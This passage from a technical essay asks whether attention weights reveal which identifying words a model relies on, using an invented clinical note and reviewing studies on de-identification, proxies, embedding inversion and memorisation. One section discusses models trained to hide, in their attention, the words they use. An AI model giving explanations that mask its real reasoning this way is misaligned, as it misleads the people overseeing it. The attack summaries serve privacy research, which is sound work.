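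None of this measures privacy, since SST-2 has no labels for identifying words. A filter that found those words perfectly would even do badly on Fu's test. If it replaced only the names and dates in medical notes, a model's diagnoses would hardly change, just as the personal details made no difference in Shen and colleagues' exam questions. By Fu's standard, the filter would seem to have picked unimportant words.

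### The privacy tests Fu describes

Fu also describes an attack on the filtered text. The attacker hides one word at a time, uses BERT to predict it, and succeeds if the prediction matches the original word. Fu gives no results for this attack and says only that the filter protects as well as CusText because both use the same replacement algorithm.

CusText replaces words throughout the text, but Fu's filter leaves 95% of words unchanged at its lightest setting, so anyone can read them.

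Choosing words by attention also breaks the mathematical guarantee. Suppose that in this note the filter would replace "Adeyemi" as sensitive, but "Okafor" in the same place would fall just short of the sensitive list and stay unchanged. If the released note says "Mensah", the original name can't have been "Okafor". The ratio in the formula is then infinite, whatever the value of ε.

Yue and colleagues avoid this problem in their system, SanText+. It fixes its list of sensitive words in advance and also replaces words not on the list with probability p, so a replacement doesn't prove that the original word was on the list. Replacing unlisted words adds ln(1/p) to the exponent of the bound, or about 1.2 at their value of p = 0.3.

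Yue and colleagues ran the guessing attack on a simpler version of their system that can replace any word. At one setting, the share of words that BERT failed to guess rose by 20% on film reviews, while accuracy fell by 4%. But the attack is a poor test for names. Even if "Okafor" appears unchanged in the released text, the attack hides it and uses BERT to guess the missing word. BERT will probably guess some other name, and the test will count "Okafor" as protected.

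Fu's remaining evidence comes from GPT-4, which identified many of the heavily weighted words as nouns, pronouns and punctuation marks. Nouns include names, but they also include words such as "pain" and "troponin" that, like punctuation marks, don't identify anyone. Fu also asked GPT-4 to rebuild sentences from the heavily weighted words, and the results were very different from the originals. Fu suggests that the method may be better suited to finding important words.

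Another system, *PrivacyRestore* (2024), starts from phrases already marked as private and uses BERT's average attention only to rank their importance in the user's query, not to find them. This ranking still assumes that attention measures importance.

### Attention on encrypted words

*Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (Sheth, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes HERALD, a system that encrypts the sensitive words in a medical text before sending it to a language model. The paper reports that the model's attention peaked on the encrypted words, which might seem to support using attention to detect sensitive words.

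HERALD chose those words with a program that recognises medical terms, plus grammar rules that add important nouns and numbers. It did not use attention. In the Okafor note, it would probably encrypt "troponin" and "pain" along with "lighthouse" and "March". It replaces each word with a meaningless string between two markers, always using the same string for the same word. "Fever", for example, might become "4;cbP".

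The attention map covers a single exam question about the fallopian tube, not about an identifiable patient. It averages all the heads in layer 16 of a 32-layer model. In the unencrypted question, attention was highest on "characteristic", "fallopian", "tube" and the correct answer. The peaks in the encrypted version may therefore show only that the model was still attending to the medical content.

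Sheth and colleagues also report that the encrypted strings received most of the attention. Length could explain much of this, because encryption splits words into more tokens and adds markers. In their measurements, encrypting the question but not the answer options lengthened the average prompt from about 60 tokens to 99. If the words to be encrypted took up 20 of the original 60 tokens, their encrypted forms would take up about 59 of the 99, and uniform attention would give them about 60% of the total.

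Length can't explain peaks on individual tokens. The unusual strings might cause them, or the repeated markers might, since BERT's separators also attract a lot of attention. The map leaves out the tokens at the start and end of the text and rescales the rest, which inflates the remaining weights if the start token was an attention sink.

A better test would replace every encrypted string with the same placeholder. If the model answered just as well, that would show the differences between the strings were unnecessary, however much attention the strings received.

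Another experiment by Sheth and colleagues is more relevant to identifying words. They encrypted more and more types of word and measured the model's accuracy on medical exam questions. Accuracy was 70.15% with common nouns encrypted, 69.75% after they added proper nouns, which include the names of people and places, 68.12% after adjectives, and 64.67% after verbs. So encrypting names reduced accuracy very little, although short exam questions probably contain few names.

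### How working detectors find identifying words

Most systems find identifying words without using attention weights. *PWC-MoE* (2025), a privacy design for language models on wireless networks, uses pattern-matching rules or a recogniser trained to label each word as identifying or not. The recogniser learns from texts in which the identifying words are known.

*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems on hospital discharge summaries. In the table, precision is the share of flagged words that were identifying, and recall is the share of identifying words that the system flagged.

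| System | Precision | Recall | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, trained on 1,000 summaries | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,446 |
| Llama 8B, trained on 1,000 summaries | 0.97 | 0.97 | 423 |
| Llama 70B, given instructions only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 10 |
| Presidio, an off-the-shelf tool | 0.61 | 0.91 | 4,931 |
| pyDeid, fixed rules and word lists | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4,490 |

These scores cover names, hospitals, dates, addresses and similar details but not occupations, so a recall of 0.99 is no evidence that ClinicalBERT would flag "lighthouse keeper". The summaries also came without real identifiers, and Zambare and colleagues filled the gaps with invented ones from a software library. A recogniser that learned patterns in the library's output might do worse on real names.

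Recognisers can also fail when used at a new hospital. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of ClinicalBERT trained on a different set of records. On discharge summaries, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.95. On 204 referral letters to rheumatologists, recall was still 0.93 but precision fell to 0.20, or about four false alarms for every correct detection. Some of the false alarms may have been names of doctors or clinics, which the annotators did not count as sensitive. Others could remove a drug or a diagnosis that a later reader needs.

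A simpler approach is to treat rare words as sensitive. SanText+ puts the least frequent 90% of the vocabulary on its sensitive list. Leaving most of the common words unchanged raised accuracy on film reviews from 0.584 to 0.794 at ε = 2. But rarity doesn't distinguish a surname such as "Okafor" from a medical term such as "troponin", and the list could miss a common word such as "March".

ProSan measures how surprising each word is in its context. If a language model gives a word probability p based on the words before it, the word's self-information is −log₂ p. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 scores 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10. In a sample of 10,000 sentences, Shen and colleagues found that names and other named entities tended to score higher than other words.

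Surprise can mislead, however. "Neil Alden Armstrong" scored lower than "Darius Mae Thompson", and Shen and colleagues consider this correct because Armstrong was a public figure. In a medical record the lower score would be a mistake, since a famous name identifies the patient to far more people. A second mention of "Okafor" would also be easier to predict than the first, though it identifies him just as well.

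Papadopoulou and colleagues tested this idea and several others on the court judgments that Pilán and colleagues' law students had annotated. Each method had to predict which of the marked phrases the annotators chose to mask.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask every marked phrase | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Language-model probabilities | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Classifier that also reads the phrase | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
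| Effect of one phrase on predicting another | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Trained recogniser | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Web search for shared pages | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Using language-model probabilities to decide what to mask worked only slightly better than masking everything. The probabilities hardly differed between the phrases that annotators masked and those they left, and the type of information, such as a name or a date, helped the classifier most. If an explicit measure of surprise is such a weak guide to which words identify someone, there is less reason to expect attention weights, which weren't designed for this purpose, to be a good one.

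Papadopoulou and colleagues designed one method to deal with combinations of details. It hides one phrase and measures how much harder another becomes to predict, but in practice it masked almost everything.

The web search is the only method in the table that checks what an outsider could find. It flags a phrase if searching for the phrase and searching for the person's name lead to the same page. Its flags were usually right, but it missed most of what annotators masked. It looked only at the first 20 results and searched for one phrase at a time, so it could not detect when only a combination of details would identify someone.

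The trained recogniser agreed best with the annotators, but that agreement is only a proxy for whether someone could identify the person, which re-identification trials test directly.

### Recognisers that use attention internally

ClinicalBERT is a transformer, so a recogniser built from attention layers can find names very well, but its attention weights may not show which words are names.

The recogniser labels each position from its final hidden state. When a head updates the position of "Okafor", it might give most of its weight to "Mr", which helps the recogniser label "Okafor" as a surname. A heatmap of that head would show "Mr" as dark and "Okafor" as pale, even though the recogniser had labelled the surname correctly. If another name was common in the training data, the recogniser might label it from the name's own hidden state, with little help from other words.

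Fu's filter and one of Zambare and colleagues' best recognisers both start from BERT, but the recogniser also learns from labelled examples and has an output layer that turns hidden states into decisions. Its success shows that the hidden states contain enough information to tell names from other words. Averaging BERT's attention weights over all its heads doesn't use that output layer or what it learned.

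### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have scored raw attention weights against labelled identifiers, though one may exist. The experiment would not be difficult, because labelled court judgments are already available and researchers can insert invented identifiers into clinical notes.

A study of this question should include at least three models: an ordinary pre-trained BERT, a model that assigns diagnosis codes, and a trained recogniser. If attention follows the training task, the three should weight identifying words differently. The researchers would need to decide in advance how to combine heads and layers, and how to treat names that the model splits into several tokens. They would also have to divide long texts, because the court judgments average 1,442 tokens and BERT reads at most 512 at a time. The attention weights in each piece would then sum to 1 separately.

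A simple score is the share of identifying words that fall in the top 10% by attention. Suppose a 1,000-word note contains 50 identifying words. The top 10% holds 100 words, so a perfect ranking would place all 50 there and a random one about 5. A ranking that placed 25 there would be much better than chance, but removing those 100 words would still leave half the identifying words in the note. Researchers should report the score separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, since a method might find surnames and miss occupations.

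High attention could pick out identifying words more often than chance even if it doesn't track how identifying they are. Names are often rare nouns near the start of a note, and models often split them into several tokens. Any of these properties could raise their weights. A test should therefore compare each identifying word with a harmless one of similar rarity, length and position, such as an unusual drug name. If the two get similar weights, a list of rare nouns would work as well with less computation.

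The researchers could check this more directly by replacing "lighthouse keeper" with a job that is equally rare in ordinary English but common in the town around the clinic. This would make the patient much harder to identify without making the phrase more familiar to the model. If the attention weights stayed about the same, they would not reflect how identifying the occupation is.

For a privacy filter, a name should be scored as found only if every mention of it is in the top 10%, because replacing three of four mentions of "Okafor" would leave the patient as easy to identify as before.

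## What lowering the attention on a word removes and what it leaves

A vendor might tell Harbour Clinic that its model "down-weights names", implying that this protects patients. The phrase could describe four situations. Someone may have seen a low weight on "Okafor" in a heatmap. The developers may have lowered the weight on the name in one layer. They may have added a mask that stops every other position from attending to the name in any layer or head. Or software may delete the name before the model reads the note.

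The table shows what each situation leaves in place.

| Situation | Direct attention to the name | Other positions that have absorbed part of the name | The name's own stored vectors | Other words that hint at the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight in a heatmap | Open | Open | Kept | Open |
| Weight lowered in one layer | Reduced there, open in other layers | Open | Kept | Open |
| Mask in every layer and head | Closed | Closed | Kept | Open |
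| Deletion before reading | Closed | Closed | None | Open |

Observing a low weight in the heatmap changes nothing in the model, so every route from the name to the output stays as it was. The other three are interventions, and they differ greatly in how much they cut.

### A neighbour that carries the name

Suppose a head in a late layer updates the last position of the Okafor note, with these invented figures. It gives "Okafor" a weight of 0.05 and "71" a weight of 0.40. Earlier layers have mixed the two words, so a quarter of the vector at "71" comes from the name. If all the vectors have the same length, the share of the head's output that comes from the name is

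$$c = \alpha_{\text{name}} + \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$$

where s is the share of another position's vector that comes from the name. The position of "71" contributes 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, which makes 0.15 in total.

The developers now lower the weight on "Okafor" to 0.005, and the freed weight goes to the start marker. This cuts the name's direct contribution by 90%, but the total falls only from 0.15 to 0.105 because "71" still carries 0.10.

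A quarter is a large share to assume for one neighbour, but "71" would match the lowered direct route with a share of just 1.25%. Brunner and colleagues also found that most of what a BERT position holds comes from other words. Real hidden states don't divide into shares this neatly, so the example shows how the route works but not how much information passes through it.

Setting the weight to zero in this head would not close the route either. *PeekKV* (2026), which deals with discarding stored tokens, works out the effect. Removing a token takes its term out of the softmax denominator and leaves the other scores unchanged, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α). If the name had a weight of 0.05, the weight on "71" would rise from 0.40 to about 0.42, and "71" would carry slightly more of the name than before. The head's output o changes by

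$$\Delta o = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(o - v)$$

where v is the value vector of the removed token. If v is close to what the head already collects from the rest of the text, removing the token hardly changes anything.

### Which layers and which positions

The effect of lowering a weight also depends on the layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes attention knockout, which sets the attention between chosen positions to zero at chosen layers. When GPT-2 and GPT-J completed factual statements, blocking attention from the last position to the subject of the statement in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the prediction by up to 60%. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied the same method to prompts in English and other languages and found the large drops in layers 10 to 20.

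So developers could truthfully report that they had cut attention to names in layer 2, even if this barely reduced the names' influence on the output. Even the most damaging knockout in GPT-2 and GPT-J left the model's answer with about 40% of its original probability. But these experiments tested recall of well-known facts, and the important layers may differ for a name in a clinical note.

The effect also depends on how widely the model spreads the information. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports that in one open model, OLMo-7B, information about a patient's gender is highly localized, while information about race is more distributed. An intervention at one place in the model would probably remove more of the information about gender than about race.

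A claim about blocked attention also has to specify which positions can no longer attend to the name. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) has a model choose between named options, each with a description, and blocks one kind of connection at a time, in every head and in either four consecutive layers or all layers. One experiment stops an option's marker from attending to the option's description, and another stops the option's name from attending to it.

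The same distinction applies to the Okafor note. If a mask stops only the last position from attending to "Okafor", information about the name can still reach that position by the neighbour route, through "71", even if the mask covers every layer.

Blocking attention also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the name, because all the other weights grow. *Deneb-Vritra* therefore blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers for comparison. An auditor could make a similar comparison by masking a harmless word with about the same weight as the name.

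### Blocking the name everywhere

A mask that covers every layer, every head and every other position blocks both the direct route and the route through neighbouring words, because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. An auditor can check this exactly by replacing "Okafor" with another surname that splits into the same number of tokens. With a complete mask, the hidden states at all other positions stay the same, so any change means that information about the name is still reaching them.

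The name's own position still holds the name. A recogniser that labels each word reads that position directly, and a system that averages all the hidden states into one vector includes it. Models also cache the keys and values for each position to avoid recomputing them. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) found that these cached vectors usually identify the token they belong to.

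Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, show that information can disappear from one vector and remain in another. They took a model that summarises hospital notes and trained it further to make its last hidden state reveal less about the patient's recorded race. A simple classifier then guessed the race with 20.3% accuracy from that state, where chance was 20%, but with about 32% accuracy from the average of all the hidden states. They did not mask any words, but a mask would need the same check on every vector that the system keeps or passes on.

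### Deleting the name before or after reading

Deleting every mention of the name before the model reads the text leaves no vector for it. Deleting the name afterwards is much less effective. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes an accidental test in which a model read a prompt with a family name in an early segment, and the researchers kept only the stored keys and values of a later segment that did not contain the name. When they reused that cache, the model could occasionally reproduce the name.

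The later words must have absorbed it while the model was reading, as "71" did in the invented example. The researchers mention this only briefly and give no rate, so we know that such leaks happen but not how often. In response, they changed their design to leave user-specific text out of the prompt when they create a reusable cache.

For Harbour Clinic, this means that deleting Mr Okafor's entry from a cache is no substitute for deleting his name from the note.

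### Do ordinary models use words they barely attend to?

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, found that BERT could distinguish physicians' biographies from surgeons' with 97.2% accuracy while giving gender words almost no attention, compared with 95.0% when those words were removed. The gap is small because the rest of a biography contains many clues to the person's occupation. Another of their tasks gives clearer evidence because they labelled biographies as male or female by the pronouns alone. BERT reached 99.9% accuracy with less than 0.001% of its attention on the pronouns, but 72.8% when the pronouns were removed.

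One can object that Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained models to hide the words they use, which ordinary training doesn't reward. Their results support this objection. In the ordinary version of BERT, gender words made up 6.5% of the biographies in the occupation task and received 13.9% of the attention, averaged over heads. In the head that attended to them most, they received 99.7%. Anyone who checked the heads one by one would have noticed the attention to gender words, although the average would have made these words look much less important.

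But the experiment also made direct attention unusually necessary. Pruthi and colleagues had blocked BERT's gender words and other words from exchanging information, so the start marker could get gender information only by attending to the gender words directly. An ordinary BERT has no such barrier, and neither did their recurrent model, an LSTM. With the weights on the pronouns set to zero, the LSTM still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies, because neighbouring words carried the information. A simpler model that does not mix information between words fell to about 50%. However, this LSTM was one of the altered models, so its result doesn't show how much information neighbouring words usually carry.

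*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) provides some evidence from models with ordinary training. In prompts that ask for a fact about a subject, the researchers stopped most of the words that state the relation from attending to the subject. They ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly those words' positions favoured each token. The correct answer fell from an average rank of 1,278 to 1,446, so the relation words' positions normally carried some information about the subject, though the shift is modest. The ordinary diagnosis-coding models that Edin and colleagues tested also depended on words that the final layer gave little weight.

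The objection is therefore partly right. A low weight is better evidence in a model with ordinary training than in one whose developers wanted a clean heatmap, especially if the weight is low in every head and layer. But neighbouring words may still carry the same information. Relying on the weight also requires knowing how the developers trained the model, which a clinic that buys one often can't check.

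### When attention thins in long records

Personal details can also receive low attention because the text is long, and a model may then handle them worse. Gu (2026) proves in *Long Context, Less Focus* that, under certain assumptions, the total attention on a fixed set of relevant tokens shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as a text grows to n tokens. This happens because each added token adds a term to the softmax denominator, while the numerator for the relevant tokens stays the same.

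Suppose ten tokens contain all the personal details in a record, and each has an exponentiated score 20 times the average for the other tokens. In a record of 1,000 tokens, the ten together receive 200/(200 + 990), or about 17% of the attention. In a record of 128,000 tokens, they receive about 0.16%.

The theorem covers a single head and assumes that the scores follow the same distribution at every length. The ten tokens could keep 17% of a head's attention in the longer record if their scores before the softmax were about 4.9 higher, and real models have many heads and layers where this could happen. Gu did not measure the attention weights of the models in the study.

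Gu measured how well models answer multiple-choice questions about personal details in long texts, such as how many phone numbers appear or which types of detail occur at least twice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by text length, in thousands of tokens.

| Model | 1K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.3 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 49.3 |
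| Mistral-123B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 58.0 | 48.7 | 38.7 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.4 | 58.8 | 45.0 | 29.9 |

All five models did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 1,000, although Mistral recovered a little after 64,000. They are about a year old or older, so current models may score higher. Qwen3-235B was less accurate at every length when Gu included each type of detail only once. A patient's occupation may well appear only once in a long record.

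These scores measure how well a model counts and recognizes personal details, not whether it leaks them. Counting also gets harder in a long text for reasons other than attention being spread over more words. Still, a model has to recognize a personal detail before it can withhold it, so a model asked to leave identifying details out of a summary will probably miss more of them in a longer record. In that setting, low attention on the details would be a warning sign.

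Thinning also affects the two routes differently. Gu points out that in models that generate text, earlier positions never attend to later text, so later text cannot dilute their attention. If the record opens with "Mr Okafor, 71", the position of "71" has only a few tokens to attend to, however long the record becomes. That position can still take in the name in full, while the weight on "Okafor" from the end of the record shrinks almost to nothing.

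### Hints that survive deletion

Deleting "Okafor" stops that word from affecting the model by any route, but the mention of the lighthouse still helps to identify him. Less obvious words can also reveal private facts by acting as proxies. A proxy is a word or measurement that isn't itself the sensitive fact but tends to occur with it.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies for race in nursing notes on about 58,000 patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes, they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that could stand in for race. They then trained classifiers on the remaining text to tell Black patients from White ones. The best AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is chance.

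Some of the proxies were diseases that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell anemia. Others reflected how nurses wrote. Words for bruising and redness pointed to White patients, perhaps because staff miss these signs on darker skin. When Adam and colleagues also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only to 0.73.

People could not detect the signs of race that the classifiers picked up. Forty-two physicians each read ten of the redacted notes and guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. In about three-quarters of cases, they called their answer a complete guess. This is a problem even for a perfectly faithful heatmap. If it highlighted "bruising", a physician would see a clinical sign and have no reason to suspect that the model was using it as a sign of race.

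A classifier can be trained to find race in the notes, so they contain the information, but a clinical model might not use it. Adam and colleagues used a simulation to test whether one would. They took real notes, invented a treatment, and created training data in which eligible Black patients received it less often. A model given only the redacted notes and each patient's eligibility learned part of the bias. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data became a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a gap of 30 became almost 10.

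Deleting gendered words can seem to hide a patient's sex if the model used to check has had too little training. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed 20 gendered words from about 1,300 clinical documents and trained BERT to predict the patient's sex. They scored its predictions by the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After one pass through the training data, the score was −0.06, compared with 0.94 on the original notes. After ten passes, it was 0.88. Clinical BERT, a version trained on hospital notes, reached 0.56.

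Deleting more words did remove most of the signal. In a much larger set of hospital notes, Minot and colleagues ranked words by how differently they occurred in men's and women's records. Removing the top 268 words reduced the score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, and removing far more brought it to about 0. Predictions of most of the ten diagnoses they tested became only slightly less accurate. The main exception was urinary tract infection. Longer training might have recovered some of the signal here too.

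Some attributes have stronger proxies than others. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, with identifying details removed and gendered language neutralised. Gender was still easy to predict, with an AUC of 0.754 even for a model that leaked less than others, but ethnicity was hard to predict for every model. By contrast, *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* found that words about sleep in children's medical notes were enough to predict race or ethnicity, with an average AUC of 0.72. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity even without words, from the values of vital signs alone.

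Proxies can also help identify the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, ran a standard de-identification tool on 222,949 notes from a New York hospital and trained BERT to predict each patient's borough, with one category for everywhere else. The AUC was 0.78 on the de-identified notes, 0.83 on the originals and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone. The tool may have missed some place names, so the AUC might be lower on properly cleaned notes. BERT also predicted the patient's sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, but this is weak evidence of proxies because de-identification rules don't require removing "he" or "she".

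Jiang and colleagues then searched a database for the patient using the predicted sex, borough, local income, insurance type and date of the note. With their best strategy, they picked the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as by guessing the most common value of each attribute. This assumes the attacker has a list of all the hospital's patients and picks at random among those who match. Most attackers would have a less complete list, but an attacker who already knew something about the patient could do better than a random pick.

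## What a model keeps of identifying text

Suppose Harbour Clinic runs the Okafor note through a language model it bought and never retrains. The model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. The note leaves traces only in the hidden states and in whatever the system computes from them, and the clinic can delete those. If the clinic trains the model on the note, the parameters change too. Those changes remain after the clinic deletes the note, and every copy of the model includes them.

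An attention weight describes how one head combined positions in one forward pass. Researchers test what the hidden states or parameters have kept by trying to recover the text from them.

### Rebuilding a note from one vector

Search systems often store each document as an embedding, a single vector that summarises the text, usually by pooling the hidden states of its tokens. Companies may hand these vectors to an outside provider on the assumption that nobody can read them.

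Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that it is unsafe to assume an embedding hides the text it was made from. They trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. An attacker embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and uses the difference to revise the guess, repeating this many times. The attacker needs the stolen embedding and a way to run texts through the same embedding model, but not that model's parameters.

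They tried the attack on notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of hospital records, with invented names in place of the real ones. Each note contained at least one name and was 32 tokens long, about the length of the Okafor note. The attack recovered 89% of full names and 26% of the notes word for word, although it was trained on Wikipedia passages. The first guess alone recovered only 11% of full names, so most of the success came from the corrections.

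Longer texts are harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model and passages from the web, exact recovery fell from 61% at about 32 tokens to 8% at about 81, though the attack still recovered most of the individual words. Adding a little random noise to each vector reduced the overlap between the recovered and original texts to 13% of its former level and made searches only 2% less accurate. However, Morris and colleagues tested the noise only against a simple attack that wasn't adapted to it.

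Later attacks needed less access or worked on newer models. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes an attack that never queries the embedding model and recovered 98% of ages and 99% of sexes from embeddings of MIMIC notes. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47% of short health-related prompts exactly from a commercial OpenAI model, compared with 15% from the older model that Morris and colleagues had used to embed hospital notes. They did not measure how many names or other personal details were recovered.

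None of these studies reports the attention weights that the embedding models gave to the recovered words. They show that a summary vector can hold a name, but not that it does so when the name has a low attention weight. A more general result covers that case.

### Different notes, different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only models, the kind that generate text. Write r(s) for the final hidden state at the last position of a text s. They proved that, with probability 1,

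$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s')$$

The probability is over the random parameters from which training starts. For any two texts, the squared distance between their last hidden states is a very smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or has zero probability of being zero at randomly drawn parameters.

To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues needed only one setting of the parameters that separates the two texts. For texts that differ before the last position, they construct an attention head that puts almost all its attention on the first word that differs. They then show that ordinary training cannot move the parameters onto the thin set. The proof requires that high attention weight only in the constructed model, so its conclusion also covers models in which every head gives the word a tiny weight.

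They checked real models as well, comparing the last hidden states of 100,000 texts in about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike.

The proof also leads to a method for recovering the text, which an attacker can use with the model's parameters and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The attacker tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same at each later position in order. This method recovered all 100 of the 20-token texts tested on GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds each. The last hidden state alone determines the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the text from it efficiently.

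Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* and recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. Most of the words they failed to recover were common function words, and they recovered content words almost perfectly. In the Okafor note, "lighthouse" should therefore be easier to recover than "a".

BERT isn't a decoder-only model, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But *ctELM* (2026) cites work by Kugler and colleagues that recovered text from BERT's hidden states. That fits Brunner and colleagues' finding that those states can be matched to words.

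### What this means for a name with a low weight

Even if every attention head gives "Okafor" a weight of only 0.001, changing the name to "Mensah" still changes the last hidden state. A low weight is therefore no evidence that the hidden states have lost the name. Only a complete mask keeps the name out of the hidden states at other positions.

The theorem guarantees that the states differ but not that they differ by much. In one Llama model, the smallest distance between the states of two texts was only 0.001 after the first layer, but 0.62 after the last. The model may also not use the difference. A hidden state can contain the surname even if the surname doesn't affect the predicted diagnosis.

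The theorem also doesn't help someone who sees only the output. If the clinic's model outputs "heart attack" for the note, thousands of other notes would have produced the same output, so nobody can work back from it to Mr Okafor. More detailed outputs reveal more. Elaasar and Lopes mention earlier work that reconstructed prompts from a model's next-token probabilities.

The risk is therefore mainly in systems that store hidden states or send them between computers. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to these systems as to systems that handle the text itself. They contrast their view with a 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's parameters are not personal data. That argument does not address hidden states.

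The commissioner's view of parameters can also be disputed. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) cites a European Data Protection Board opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. In most cases, the organisation responsible must show that the chance of the model reproducing personal data is insignificant.

### How a name gets into the parameters

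Training changes the parameters to reduce a loss. For a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, the loss on a text is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of each term with respect to that token's score, before the softmax, is p − 1. If the model gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.001 after "Mr", the gradient is −0.999. For a predictable word with a probability of 0.9, it is −0.1. The surprising surname therefore pushes its own score up about ten times as hard.

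The attention weight on "Okafor" does not enter this loss term, which measures how well the model predicts the name. The model predicts the first mention of the name at the position of "Mr", before the name is part of its input, so no head can have given the name any weight yet. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, but its input also has a blank where the name was. An attention weight on the name measures how the name serves as context for other positions.

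A model rarely memorizes a name from a single training step. Boutet and colleagues found that their models most often reproduced the identifiers that were repeated most in the training data, some of them up to 200 times. Medical records repeat a lot of text because staff copy it from one note to the next. A heatmap of the Okafor note can't show how many other notes mention him.

General knowledge can also look like memorisation. A model that continues "troponin" with "raised" may only have learned how doctors write. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) gives a common definition of extractable memorisation: when prompted with the text that came before a passage in the training data, the model reproduces the passage by always picking the most likely next token. A stricter test plants a random string in the training data. A model can't infer such a string from other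 records, so if it reproduces the string, it must have memorised it.

### From weak probes to reproduced notes

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, asked whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on identifiable notes. They trained BERT on about 1.2 million MIMIC-III notes with invented patient names. They gave it sentences of the form "[patient name] has ___" and measured how likely it was to fill the blank with each possible condition.

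The table's first column of results shows how well the scores picked out the patient's true conditions. The second shows how well the model's predictions of a last name, given the first name, separated patients named in the notes from other patients. Both are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training text | Finding the patient's conditions | Detecting names in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with invented names | 0.53 | 0.50 |
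| Patient's name added to every sentence | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Only artificial sentences pairing names with conditions | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| No model: rank conditions by how common they are | 0.93 | – |

The first model scored 0.61 when conditions were taken from billing codes, still far below the 0.93 from ranking codes by frequency. Lehman and colleagues also trained a classifier to find patients' conditions from BERT's hidden states, and it did slightly better without the patient's name. So these probes recovered very little about individuals.

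This was a favourable case for privacy, because only 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a patient's last name. The third row suggests that BERT can form some link between names and conditions if the training text consists of little else. Lehman and colleagues warned that stronger attacks might succeed and that models built to generate text might memorise more. They advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified data.

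Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, confirmed that concern. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a text-generating model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients, and tested how much it revealed to attackers who could only prompt it and read its output.

An attacker who knew public facts about the patient, such as age, occupation and marital status, got little verbatim text and could identify sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the attacker supplied the patient's name and date of birth, along with the date, provider and practice of their last appointment, the model reproduced text from the patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs, drawing on an average of 2.81 different notes per output. These outputs also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not, with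 an AUC of 0.91. The AUC for HIV was 0.82.

Billing staff, relatives or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could have those details. Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it to check that the model wasn't just guessing from those details.

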